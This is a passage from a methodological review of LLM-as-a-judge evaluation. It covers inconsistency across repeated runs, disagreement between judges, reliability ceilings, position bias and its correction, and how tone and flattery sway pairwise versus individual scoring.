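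Reasoning may make a judge less consistent. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two systems' answers to 500 questions from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chatbot questions. The model judged each pair in both orders at a temperature of zero. When Yorke repeated the identical process, 21.2% of the outcomes changed between a win, a loss and a tie if the judge wrote out its reasoning, compared with only 2.0–7.0% if the prompt asked for the verdict alone. A likely explanation is that small rounding differences have more chances to alter a long written analysis, and with it the verdict.

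But those shorter prompts also left out other instructions, and one of the prompts raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%, so the reasoning may not be the only cause. The 21.2% is also less serious than it looks, because most changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of the outcomes switched from one winner to the other. Yorke also deliberately chose two systems of almost equal strength, which produces many close comparisons. When the judge rated the two answers exactly even, a rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% when it strongly preferred one. Yorke cites a study by Krishna Chytanya Ayyagari, who ran four judges ten times at a temperature of zero and found that 0.13–9.7% of verdicts changed.

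Stronger judges seem to be fairly consistent when they score long documents individually. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, used a 26-item rubric to grade complete projects with code and a short paper. When the same grader scored the same project three times, the scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 graded 15 handwritten university exams twice, a week apart. The reliability was 0.96, and no exam received a different grade the second time. Both studies add up marks for many separate items, so errors on individual items partly cancel out, which can't happen with a single overall score.

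### Voting over repeated runs

A simple remedy for inconsistent verdicts is to run the same comparison several times and take the majority. To find out how many runs this takes, Yagubyan drew random samples from the 50 verdicts on each pair and checked how often the majority of the sample matched the majority of all 50. The match rate was 86.6% for a single verdict, about 90% for a majority of three, and 95% for a majority of 11.

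The figure of 11 is an average over very different pairs. For pairs with a flip rate below 10%, three verdicts were enough to reach 95%. For the others, 15 verdicts reached only 90%, and even 50 fell short of 95%. Simple probability explains the difference. If a judge picks the first report in 90% of runs, the majority of three runs will favour it 97% of the time. If the judge picks it in 60% of runs, the majority of 11 runs will favour it only 75% of the time, and 51 runs raise this to about 93%. Voting therefore needs the fewest runs for pairs on which single verdicts are already consistent. When the first few verdicts are split, recording the pair as close may be more sensible than continuing to run the judge.

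Voting makes a verdict more stable, but Yagubyan's test can't show whether it also makes the verdict more accurate, because the test compares verdicts with the same judge's majority. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) compared votes with human labels. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, each judged three times whether summaries were faithful to their sources. Taking the majority raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. Switching off the randomness instead left accuracy slightly below that of the average single run. It therefore isn't a substitute for voting, because it makes the judge repeat one answer without averaging out the error in it.

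Comparing whole systems takes fewer repeated runs than getting the right verdict on one pair. Between Yorke's first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, but 56 moved towards one system and 49 towards the other, so the changes mostly cancelled out. Across all three runs of the standard prompt, the overall scores stayed within about one point of each other. Even a difference that small can matter when systems are close. The three runs would have placed the same system 11th, 7th and 11th on a leaderboard of 28. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran a GPT-4o mini judge ten times and found that the uncertainty was small compared with the full range of scores, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models.

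### Different judges

Repeating a judgement can't remove disagreements between judges. Even after 50 votes each, Yagubyan's two judges had the same majority verdict on only 22 of the 29 pairs. In Yorke's study, agreement between repeated runs of GPT-4.1 was 0.763 on a version of Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.435 to 0.549 among GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Many disagreements between judges are harmless when the aim is to rank systems. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models follow instructions, three judges disagreed about how high to score but ranked 14 models almost identically (Spearman's rho between the rankings was 0.972 to 0.981).

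Disagreements between judges about particular systems change the order. GPT-OSS 120B, one of the three judges in *ComplexIF*, ranked itself two places higher than the other judges did. Alexander found that models scored their own final projects about 9 percentage points higher than the other graders did. If a developer used one of these models as the only judge, rerunning the evaluation would give that model much the same advantage, and the developer couldn't detect it from the scores.

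### Why more questions can't replace another judge

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) worked out how much each source of variation limits a benchmark. The method comes from educational testing, where researchers use it to separate differences between students from differences between examiners. Anand treats each score as an overall average plus separate effects for the system, the question, the judge and each combination of these, plus random variation between runs.

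If all systems answer the same questions and face the same judges, three of these effects cancel out: how hard the question is, how strict the judge is, and how strict the judge is on that question. They raise or lower every system's score equally. Four sources of error remain:

| Variance | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| System by question (SQ) | One consultant writes better about small towns | More questions |
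| System by judge (SJ) | One judge favours a consultant's style | More judges |
| System by question by judge (SQJ) | One judge favours a consultant's report on one town | More questions or judges |
| Random variation between runs (E) | A judge gives the same report a different score | More questions, judges or runs |

With q questions, j judges and r runs, the total error variance is:

error = SQ / q + SJ / j + SQJ / (q × j) + E / (q × j × r)

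Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between systems, whose variance is S:

reliability = S / (S + error)

Now suppose that there is only one judge, so j is 1. As the number of questions grows, every term divided by q shrinks towards zero. Only SJ is left, which sets a ceiling on reliability:

ceiling = S / (S + SJ)

If S is 4, SJ is 1, and the other three variances add up to 30, the reliability with 30 questions and one judge is 4 / (4 + 1 + 1), or 0.67. With 300 questions it is 4 / (4 + 1 + 0.1), or 0.78. Adding more questions with the same judge cannot raise it above 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.80. Adding a second judge halves the SJ term and raises this ceiling to 4 / (4 + 0.5), or 0.89.

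Likewise, if a judge always gives one of the consultants two points too many, scoring reports on a thousand more towns will give a very precise estimate of that judge's opinion, but the estimate will still be two points too high. Only scores from other judges can reveal the error.

*CyclicJudge* (2026) found a similar pattern on MT-Bench. Differences between questions were the largest source of variance in a single score, but differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance in the overall result. Some of that was probably because some judges were stricter than others in general. Such differences cancel out when systems are compared, so the figure probably overstates how much judges affect rankings.

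### The ceiling for individual scores

Anand estimated these variances from 350,000 judgements. The main experiment used 42 systems, made by giving each of 14 models three sets of instructions. Nine judges scored the answers individually on a scale of 0 to 5, three times each. The questions came from three chatbot benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a set of questions that Anand selected because systems' answers to them differed widely in quality.

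The service that Anand used to reach the models stored earlier replies, and at first it returned exact copies of them for 99.8% of the repeated requests. Without noticing this, Anand would have concluded that the judges never varied. Any study that reports perfect consistency should rule out stored replies as the cause.

Three of the nine judges were included to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of a model already on the panel. The other six were current models from two companies. The table shows the single-judge ceiling for both groups and how many judges it would take, with 30 questions and three runs, to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common minimum.

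| Questions | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed, from the nine | Judges needed, from the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

None of the four ceilings reaches 0.8 with nine judges, but three do with six current judges. The fourth, MT-Bench, falls short by only 0.002, and its 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so we can't tell whether its ceiling is below 0.8. A ceiling always exists, but with good judges and well-chosen questions it can be high enough not to matter much.

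The judging instructions also made a large difference. The main experiment used a general rubric for all four sets of questions. Anand then repeated the MT-Bench part with that benchmark's own prompt template, its 1–10 scale, and reference answers for the mathematics, reasoning and coding questions. For the same systems, questions and judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. The template, scale and reference answers changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

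The ceiling also depends on which systems are compared, because it measures disagreement relative to how far apart the systems are. Among only the ten newest models, differences between systems made up 1.9–4.2% of the variance in scores on three of the four question sets. A benchmark that reliably separates old models from new ones may therefore still be poor at separating the best models from each other. Treating each model as one system, instead of counting it once for each of its three sets of instructions, lowered the nine-judge ceiling for MT-Bench from 0.600 to 0.404.

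### The ceiling for pairwise comparison

For the pairwise part of the study, Anand compared 12 systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini. Four judges compared the answers to 24 questions, twice in each order. Anand had to drop incomplete data, which left 11 systems and 19 questions. The variance between systems was 0.0801 and the system-by-judge variance was 0.0011, so the ceiling was:

0.0801 / (0.0801 + 0.0011) = 0.986

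This result is an average over both orders. Systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first, so a pairwise test that uses only one order can be seriously biased despite a high ceiling.

On these figures, one judge ranks systems by pairwise comparison almost as well as many judges do. Anand concludes that the low ceilings come from scoring answers individually with a rubric, not from a general weakness of LLM judges. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than the difference between 0.600 and 0.986 makes it seem.

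The estimate of how much systems differ is rough because there were only 11 of them. They ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4-mini, released years later, and such a wide range raises the ceiling. When Anand left out the oldest models, the ceiling was 0.954 with the system's answer first and 0.974 with the opponent's answer first. The 95% interval for the more precise of these estimates was 0.824 to 0.983. With six current judges, the ceilings for individual scores on three of the four question sets were 0.829, 0.918 and 0.929, all inside this interval. These figures contradict Anand's argument that even the bottom of the interval is above every ceiling for individual scores, for which Anand cites a range of 0.600 to 0.798.

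Besides the format, the pairwise part of the study also differs in having fewer systems, questions and judges, and a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini. Judges may agree more easily on whether a system beat GPT-4o-mini than on which of two strong systems is better. A fair test would use the same systems, questions and judges in both formats. Anand's results suggest that pairwise comparison reduces disagreement about particular systems, but they don't show by how much when the judges are good.

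### The smallest difference a judge can detect

A reliability of 0.9 doesn't tell a developer whether a new version of a system is really better than the old one. For that, Anand calculates the minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap between two systems that would stand out from the noise at the usual 95% level:

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error)

The 2 accounts for error in both systems' scores. If the true gap is exactly this large, a test will detect it only about half the time, so a developer can be confident of finding an improvement only if the true gap is larger.

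| Format | 30 questions, one judge | Benchmark's usual number of questions, one judge |
|---|---|---|
| Individual scores (0 to 5) | 0.58–1.24 points | 0.41–1.24 points |
| Pairwise comparison (win rate) | 19.1 percentage points | 9.8–10.1 percentage points |

The figures for individual scores come from the panel of nine judges, so a panel of current models should do better. The pairwise figures are for 500 questions on Arena-Hard, which is the usual number, and 805 on AlpacaEval 2.

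Points on a scale and win rates aren't directly comparable, but dividing the minimum detectable difference by the standard deviation between systems makes them roughly so. This ratio was 1.57 to 2.67 for individual scoring with 30 questions, and about 0.7 for pairwise comparison. The lower ratio favours pairwise comparison, although the wide range of systems in that part of the study again makes it look better.

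Many published improvements are smaller than these limits. Anand collected 60 improvements in individual scores from other papers and converted them to a 0–5 scale, where the median was 0.28 points. All 17 of the improvements on MT-Bench were smaller than 0.54 points, the smallest difference that one judge can detect with the benchmark's 80 questions. Among 53 published improvements in win rate, the median was 7.0 percentage points, and 70% were below the pairwise limit. These improvements could still be real, but they would be hard to confirm with a single judge.

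Anand says the pairwise limit is high because 7 points is a small effect to detect from a few hundred verdicts. But the system-by-judge variance alone sets a limit that no number of questions can lower:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011) ≈ 0.092

That is 9.2 percentage points, almost as much as the 9.8 points for 805 questions, so most of the error comes from relying on one judge. In Anand's own figures, adding a second judge also lowers the limit for 805 questions to 7.1 points. The ceiling can be 0.986 even with a limit of 9 points because the systems were far apart, so one judge could rank them well overall and still fail to separate two that were close together.

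The 9.2-point limit is uncertain because Anand's estimates of the system-by-judge variance range from 0.00034 to 0.00207, depending on the order of the answers and which systems are included. Those values would put the limit between about 5 and 13 points.

When the goal is to rank systems, adding judges is usually a better use of calls than repeating runs. With a budget of 120 calls per system on MT-Bench, Anand calculates that the best plan is 30 questions, four judges and one run. A single run was best at every budget, because a new question or judge averages out run-to-run noise just as a repeat does and also reduces other errors. Yagubyan's figure of 11 runs is the average number of repeats needed for the majority verdict on a single pair to settle, which is different from the number needed to rank systems.

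### When judges agree for the wrong reason

The ceiling measures reliability, not validity. If all the judges preferred longer answers by the same amount, they would not disagree about particular systems and the ceiling would be 1. The formula would count the preference for length as a real difference between systems. Anand found that answer length explained 13–17% of the variance between systems' scores on the three public benchmarks. Longer answers may sometimes be better, but some of this effect is probably a shared bias.

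Using judges from different companies helps to expose such biases. In a separate test with five open-weight judges, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement between model families as within them. Judges from one company may therefore agree because they share preferences, which makes them look more reliable than they are. Models from different companies can also share preferences, especially if they were trained on similar data.

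Language model judges can also agree with each other much more often than they agree with people. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared research ideas in pairs. They gave the same verdict 82.0% of the time, but matched human verdicts only 63.7% and 65.0% of the time, respectively. A shared bias could explain this, but so could inconsistency among the people, who agreed with each other only 44.0% of the time.

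Anand tested the link between reliability and accuracy with SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts have scored. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. Kendall's tau between the judges' ranking of the systems and the experts' ranking rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and stopped improving well before the largest panel. Across all the panels, the judges found the experts' top three systems 23–32% of the time, compared with 18.8% for guessing.

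## How far does the order of presentation sway a pairwise verdict?

A pairwise prompt has to put one document first, and that order alone can decide the verdict. If an LLM judge picks whichever document comes first, its verdict is no evidence of which one is better. Individual scoring removes the effect of document order because the judge sees only one document, though the order of other parts of the prompt could still affect the score.

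### Measuring position bias

Researchers measure position bias by having the judge compare each pair twice, with the order of the documents swapped the second time. Consistency is the share of pairs for which the same document wins twice or both runs end in a tie. In each inconsistent pair, the judge leaned towards either the first position or the second. A judge that tossed a coin would be inconsistent on half the pairs but would favour both positions equally, while one that always picked the first document would be inconsistent on every pair.

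Random variation between runs also lowers consistency, so a careful study measures it separately. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) did so in *Judging the Judges* by repeating some comparisons in the same order. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o gave the same verdict in almost 100% of these repeats but in only 76% of pairs when they swapped the order, so nearly all of its inconsistency came from the order.

### Early findings

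In 2023, Zheng and colleagues made a deliberately hard test for their judges by having GPT-3.5 write both answers to each question. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs, favoured whichever answer came first on 30.0% and favoured whichever came second on 5.0%. Claude-v1 was consistent on only 23.8% and favoured the first answer on the rest, apart from a few replies in the wrong format. In one example, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and called whichever came first more detailed.

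In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed that the order could decide which of two chatbots won. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 2.5% of 80 questions when its answer came first and on 82.5% when its answer came second. GPT-4 favored the first answer instead, and Vicuna won 51.3% of the time in first place and 23.8% in second. Both judges' prompts included an instruction not to let the order affect their judgment.

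The direction of the bias can also change with the task. Among the 15 judges that Shi and colleagues tested, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most consistent on MT-Bench, at 82%, and neither favoured the first or second answer. On a set of software development tasks, GPT-4 favoured the first answer and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the second. So a developer can't measure a judge's bias on one task and subtract it from the results on another.

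### Why close pairs are the most vulnerable

Suppose a judge adds two points of quality to whichever report comes first. A report that is five points better than the other wins in either order, but if it is only one point better, whichever report comes first wins. The same bias therefore changes the verdict only when the difference in quality is smaller than two points.

The early results fit this explanation. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 was consistent 98.8% of the time when comparing GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but only 67.5% of the time when comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1. Consistency also varied by subject. It was 86% for mathematics and coding pairs, but only 42% for writing and 36% for humanities. Writing and humanities are closer to reports and essays, which rarely have a single right answer.

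Shi and colleagues also found that consistency rose with the difference in quality, and that the length of the answers had very little effect. But their measure of quality is partly circular because it uses the judges' own win rates, with each inconsistent pair counting as half a win. A judge that was inconsistent on every pair would give every system a win rate of 50%, so the systems would seem equally good even if they weren't.

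*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) avoided this problem by using human ratings. Six judges compared 200 school texts that teachers had rated for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays with human marks. The table shows consistency for the quarter of pairs with the closest human ratings and the quarter with the furthest apart, and in how many of all the inconsistent pairs the judge chose whichever document came first.

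| Judge | School texts: close / far | Inconsistent pairs favouring first | Essays: close / far | Inconsistent pairs favouring first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% / 90% | 61% | 74% / 85% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% / 96% | 97% | 62% / 84% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% / 97% | 89% | 77% / 94% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% / 96% | 99% | 78% / 95% | 86% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% / 46% | 100% | 19% / 53% | 100% |

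Every judge was more consistent on the far pairs. When GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent, it almost always favoured the first document for the school texts and the second for the essays.

Brocai and Becker argue that position bias harms a ranking less than these figures suggest, because mistakes on close pairs barely change the order. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 22% of all the school text pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet its ranking correlated with the teachers' ranking at 0.676, almost as high as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.691. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on pairs far apart in quality predicted the accuracy of the ranking much better than overall consistency did. Position bias is therefore less of a concern when sorting 200 essays, but it still matters when choosing between two similarly good drafts.

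The difference in quality between two documents may have a weaker effect when the documents are more complex. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) had a model compare pairs of research papers. Verdicts were more consistent when the papers' review scores were further apart, but the relationship was weak.

### What causes the bias?

Nobody has fully explained why models have this bias. Zheng and colleagues suspected that it comes from either the training data or the way these models process text from left to right. Such a model can draw on the first document while processing the second, but not the reverse. This difference doesn't explain why some judges favour the first document and others the second.

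Part of the order effect comes from the labels. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose from 23.8% to 56.2%, and its remaining bias was mostly towards the second answer. It had apparently preferred the name "Assistant A" as well as the first position. Most prompts give the label A to whichever document comes first, so swapping the documents changes both position and label and can't separate the two effects.

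Worked examples in the prompt can add position bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer to multiple-choice questions among positions A to D. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy differed between the best and worst positions by 1.6 points without examples and by 10.1 points with five examples. This may be because the right answers in the examples weren't spread evenly over the four positions.

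### Current judges

*Reliability without Validity* measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50% on MT-Bench, with every pair judged in both orders. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models didn't always have smaller gaps. GPT-4o, released almost two years before GPT-5.4, had a gap of 4.5 points.

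These figures understate how many verdicts depend on the order. If the judge picks the same document in both orders, each position gets one win, so only inconsistent pairs can move the win rate away from 50%. Even if they all favor the same position, they move it by only half their share of the pairs. Ignoring ties, Qwen's gap of 19.2 points therefore means that at least 38% of its pairs were inconsistent. Claude's gap of 0.4 points could mean that almost none were, or that many were but favored each position about equally.

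Studies that count inconsistent pairs directly show that they are still common. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers that contain advertising, swapping the order changed 31.4% of verdicts on average across eight judges, and 24.4% for the best judge. These figures include changes to or from a tie. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistency rates of 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for the older Llama 3 8B.

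Some judges favour the second position, unlike GPT-4o-mini in Yagubyan's experiment, which favoured the first. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on pairs of news summaries, shown in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent on 908 pairs, choosing whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. In this test GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary, by 273 pairs to 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a much weaker preference, at 68 to 38.

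Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, report that GPT-4o gave the same verdict in both orders on only 13% of pairs of translated programs, and they recommend individual scoring instead. This result is hard to interpret because they also report a consistency of 17% and an accuracy of 65% for another judging method based on GPT-4o. At most one of two conflicting verdicts on a pair can be right, so if the accuracy covers both orders, it can't be higher than 17% plus half of the remaining 83%, or about 59%. The study may have compared the labels A and B without allowing for the swap, in which case a low figure would be a sign of consistency.

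Reasoning before the verdict seems to help, at least for small models. Jayarao and colleagues found that Qwen 3 4B was consistent on 83.4% of pairs without reasoning and 91.3% with it. Most of the gain came from questions that required reasoning, where consistency rose from 76.4% to 96.4%. On ordinary chat it stayed at 95.3%. In the multiple-choice tests by Li, Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy hardly depended on where the right answer appeared when reasoning mode was on. But those questions have one right answer, so they don't show how order affects the verdict when two documents are almost equally good.

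Having a judge write a short explanation doesn't always make it less sensitive to order. Wang and colleagues, who tested averages over token probabilities, also measured how much a judge's answers changed after an order swap. Leaving out the explanation always reduced the average squared change, which gives large changes extra weight, but sometimes increased the simple average. Explanations concentrate a judge's probabilities on one answer, so a swap that changes the verdict may reverse it completely.

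Few of these tests use long documents. The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Li, Li and colleagues, in which one of 20 documents in the prompt contained the answer to a question. Moving that document changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by at most 2.1 points in English, compared with 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Strong models can therefore find a fact almost anywhere in a long prompt, but comparing two long reports is a different task.

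### What an order swap can fix

Suppose that one consultant's reports win 59.3% of comparisons when they come first and 50.7% when they come second, an 8.6-point difference like the one Anand found. The average is:

(59.3 + 50.7) / 2 = 55%

If being presented first helps both consultants equally, it raises a consultant's win rate by 4.3 points in one order and lowers it by 4.3 in the other, so averaging the two orders cancels the effect.

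The average win rate doesn't show how many verdicts depended on the order. Leaving ties aside, a 55% win rate could mean that the judge preferred this consultant's report in both orders for 50.7% of pairs, the other consultant's in both orders for 40.7%, and whichever came first for the remaining 8.6%. It could also mean that the judge was inconsistent on 31.4% of pairs, choosing whichever report came first on 20% and whichever came second on 11.4%. The win rate is the same because each inconsistent pair counts as half a win. Reporting consistency alongside the win rate distinguishes the two cases.

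When most pairs are inconsistent, averaging the win rates from the two orders makes a contest look closer than it was. Vicuna's win rates of 2.5% and 82.5% against ChatGPT average 42.5%, which makes the two models look almost equal. However, the verdicts conflicted on 66 of the 80 questions. If no verdicts were ties, ChatGPT won in both orders on 13 of the other 14 questions and Vicuna on one.

Judging a single pair in both orders often reveals the bias but not which document is better. If each document wins once, the usual rule is to record a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did and as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) still does with GPT-5.1 as the judge. A tie is correct if the documents are equally good, but the rule also hides any real difference smaller than the bias.

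Averaging scores or probabilities keeps more information. If a report's probability of winning is 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, so it still wins overall. Wang, Li and colleagues averaged scores this way, comparing six GPT-4 runs in one order with three runs in each order. Accuracy against human verdicts rose from 60.9% with one order to 62.5% with both for GPT-4, and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT. With only 80 questions, these gains amount to one question for GPT-4 and two or three for ChatGPT.

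Running only one order can rank systems incorrectly even if every system appears in the same position. Suppose a benchmark compares two systems with a fixed opponent and always shows the opponent second. The first system wins 59.3% of its comparisons and the second wins 57%. With the order reversed, they win 50.7% and 55%. The first system leads by 2.3 points when only the original order is used, but the second leads by 56% to 55% when the two orders are averaged. The bias would cancel out only if being shown first helped both systems equally, which is unlikely when one system is much closer in quality to the opponent than the other.

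### Random order, both orders or calibration?

Judging each pair once, in random order, takes half as many calls as judging it in both orders. Individual verdicts are still biased, but neither system gets an advantage on average. This can be the better plan when there are enough questions. For example, 200 calls cover 100 questions in both orders or 200 questions in random order. If the true win rate is 55% and 8.6% of pairs are inconsistent, the standard error is about 4.8 points for the first plan and 3.5 for the second. Judging in both orders makes more sense when new questions are hard to get or when each verdict matters, as in choosing between two reports.

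Calibration tries to correct the judge's verdicts instead of cancelling the bias out. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) runs a sample of pairs in three arrangements that vary the documents' order and labels. It then fits a curve that converts the judge's raw probability of answering A into a corrected one, so that the arrangements agree as closely as possible. If the judge leans towards A, for example, the curve might turn a raw probability of 0.7 into 0.5. The method needs no human verdicts, and once the curve is fitted, each new pair needs only one call.

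| Method | Calls for 1,000 pairs | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed order | 1,000 | One system may have an advantage |
| Random order | 1,000 | Individual verdicts are still biased |
| Both orders | 2,000 | Inconsistent pairs become ties |
| CalibraEval, fitted on 100 pairs | 1,200 | One correction has to suit every pair |

CalibraEval helped weaker judges the most. Averaged over three benchmarks, chance-corrected agreement between the arrangements rose from 0.41 to 0.46 for ChatGPT, but only from 0.781 to 0.785 for GPT-4o. Switching from ChatGPT to GPT-4o would therefore have raised agreement far more than calibrating ChatGPT did. The method also needs token probabilities, which are probably less informative when a judge reasons before giving its verdict.

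Telling the judge to be fair is unreliable. In the CalibraEval experiments, an instruction to ignore order and length lowered average agreement for five of the six judges. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, three worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but made each call four times as expensive. Judging each pair in both orders only doubles the cost. The examples also moved GPT-3.5's bias from the first position to the second. Training may be a more lasting solution. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes methods that reward a judge during training for giving the same verdict in both orders, as well as for being right.

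### Does individual scoring have order effects?

Individual scoring has order effects too, but they come from the order in which the rubric lists the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out that a rubric with a description for each score resembles a multiple-choice question. They listed the descriptions for a 1–5 scale in ten orders, so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference.

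This bias affects comparisons between documents less than position bias does. Prompts normally list the scores in the same order every time, so the bias tends to push every document's score in the same direction, as a strict judge does.

The order of the criteria also matters. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. The effect was statistically significant for 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. A document's accuracy score may therefore depend partly on where the rubric lists accuracy, so two sets of scores are comparable only if the criteria were in the same order.

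Xu and colleagues also found that averaging over the ten orders of the scale changed the top-scored answer for 15–41% of questions. Some of these changes probably have nothing to do with bias, because averaging ten scores also breaks ties. That would explain why the top answer changed for 21–38% of questions even with GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least bias.

Averaging over three random orders produced 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that averaging over ten did, while repeating one order ten times produced only 8%. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, but adding a worked example for each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

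Scoring two documents in one prompt reintroduces position bias. In the Vicuna test, ChatGPT showed an extreme preference for the second answer even though the prompt asked for two separate scores. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for two scores instead of a choice, its consistency fell from 65.0% to 51.2%. Wang and colleagues, in their work on token probabilities, found the most position bias when they asked a judge to rank a whole list directly. A developer who wants scores that don't depend on the other documents should therefore score each document in a new conversation.

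## Does seeing two documents together make a judge more superficial?

Suppose the town council asks both consultants to state the cost of the charging depot, stay within four pages and end with a recommendation. Both new reports do all three, but one sounds confident and the other hesitant. If an LLM judge has to say which report follows the instructions better, it should call a tie. But a judge that sees both reports may look for a difference, find only the tone, and choose the confident one. A judge that scores each report individually can't compare them, and may give both full marks.

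A distractor feature is a property, such as a confident tone, that is irrelevant to the stated criterion but sways the judge. Critics of pairwise comparison argue that it is more vulnerable to distractor features than individual scoring, because a choice between two equally good documents has to depend on whatever differs between them. Yagubyan found that such a choice can also be close to random. Repeating the comparison exposes randomness but doesn't show whether a distractor feature swayed the judge.

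### Rounding or distraction?

If tone changes more pairwise verdicts than individual scores, the reason may just be rounding. Suppose a confident tone adds 0.3 points to a judge's impression of a report in both formats. When two reports are otherwise equal, a pairwise judge that never calls a tie picks the confident one every time. A judge that gives whole-number scores gives them different scores only about 30% of the time. Individual scoring then looks far more robust even though the judge is equally biased in both formats.

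The other possibility is that seeing the documents together makes the judge give more weight to tone, or less to substance. Adding a real flaw to the confident report helps tell these explanations apart. Suppose it now leaves out the depot, which costs it a full point and puts it 0.7 points behind. If rounding is the only difference between the formats, the pairwise judge picks the better report every time, while the individual scores still tie in 30% of cases. If the pairwise judge instead picks the flawed report more often than individual scoring does, rounding can't be the reason.

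### Confident, wordy and flattering rewrites

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, call the problem distracted evaluation. Let y be a response to a question x, and let p be the criterion that the judge has to apply. Adding a distractor feature f to the response gives y_f, which is just as good by that criterion. The evaluation R is distracted if it changes anyway:

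R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p), although p(y) = p(y_f)

The researchers tested three kinds of rewrite, which made a response more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges were four open-weight models, one small and one large from each of the Llama and Qwen families. In pairwise comparison, each judge saw each pair in both orders and could call a tie. In individual scoring, each judge used a scale of 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged over the token probabilities.

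One experiment used 400 prompts that each combined a question with three formatting instructions that software can check. For example, one prompt required a three-paragraph explanation of how to pay taxes, with certain keywords included and bullet points in one paragraph. The judges were told to consider only the formatting and ignore length. When two responses followed the formatting instructions equally well, individual scores tied in 84.6–93.2% of cases, depending on the judge, while pairwise verdicts tied in only 2.4–7.3%. An assertive tone swayed the larger judges most, while the smaller ones often preferred the wordy version.

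A tie was always correct in this experiment, so the results can't distinguish a careful judge from an insensitive one. The number of ties is surprising, since averages over token probabilities are almost never identical for two different texts. Tripathi and colleagues presumably rounded them before counting ties, which would have hidden small effects of tone.

One experiment on MT-Bench first recorded which of two answers each judge preferred. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer, under instructions not to change facts or correct mistakes, and the judge evaluated the pair again. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases under pairwise comparison and 9% under individual scoring. Larger judges were no more resistant. An assertive rewrite flipped 42.5% of Llama 3.3 70B's pairwise verdicts, compared with 33.3% of Llama 3.2 3B's.

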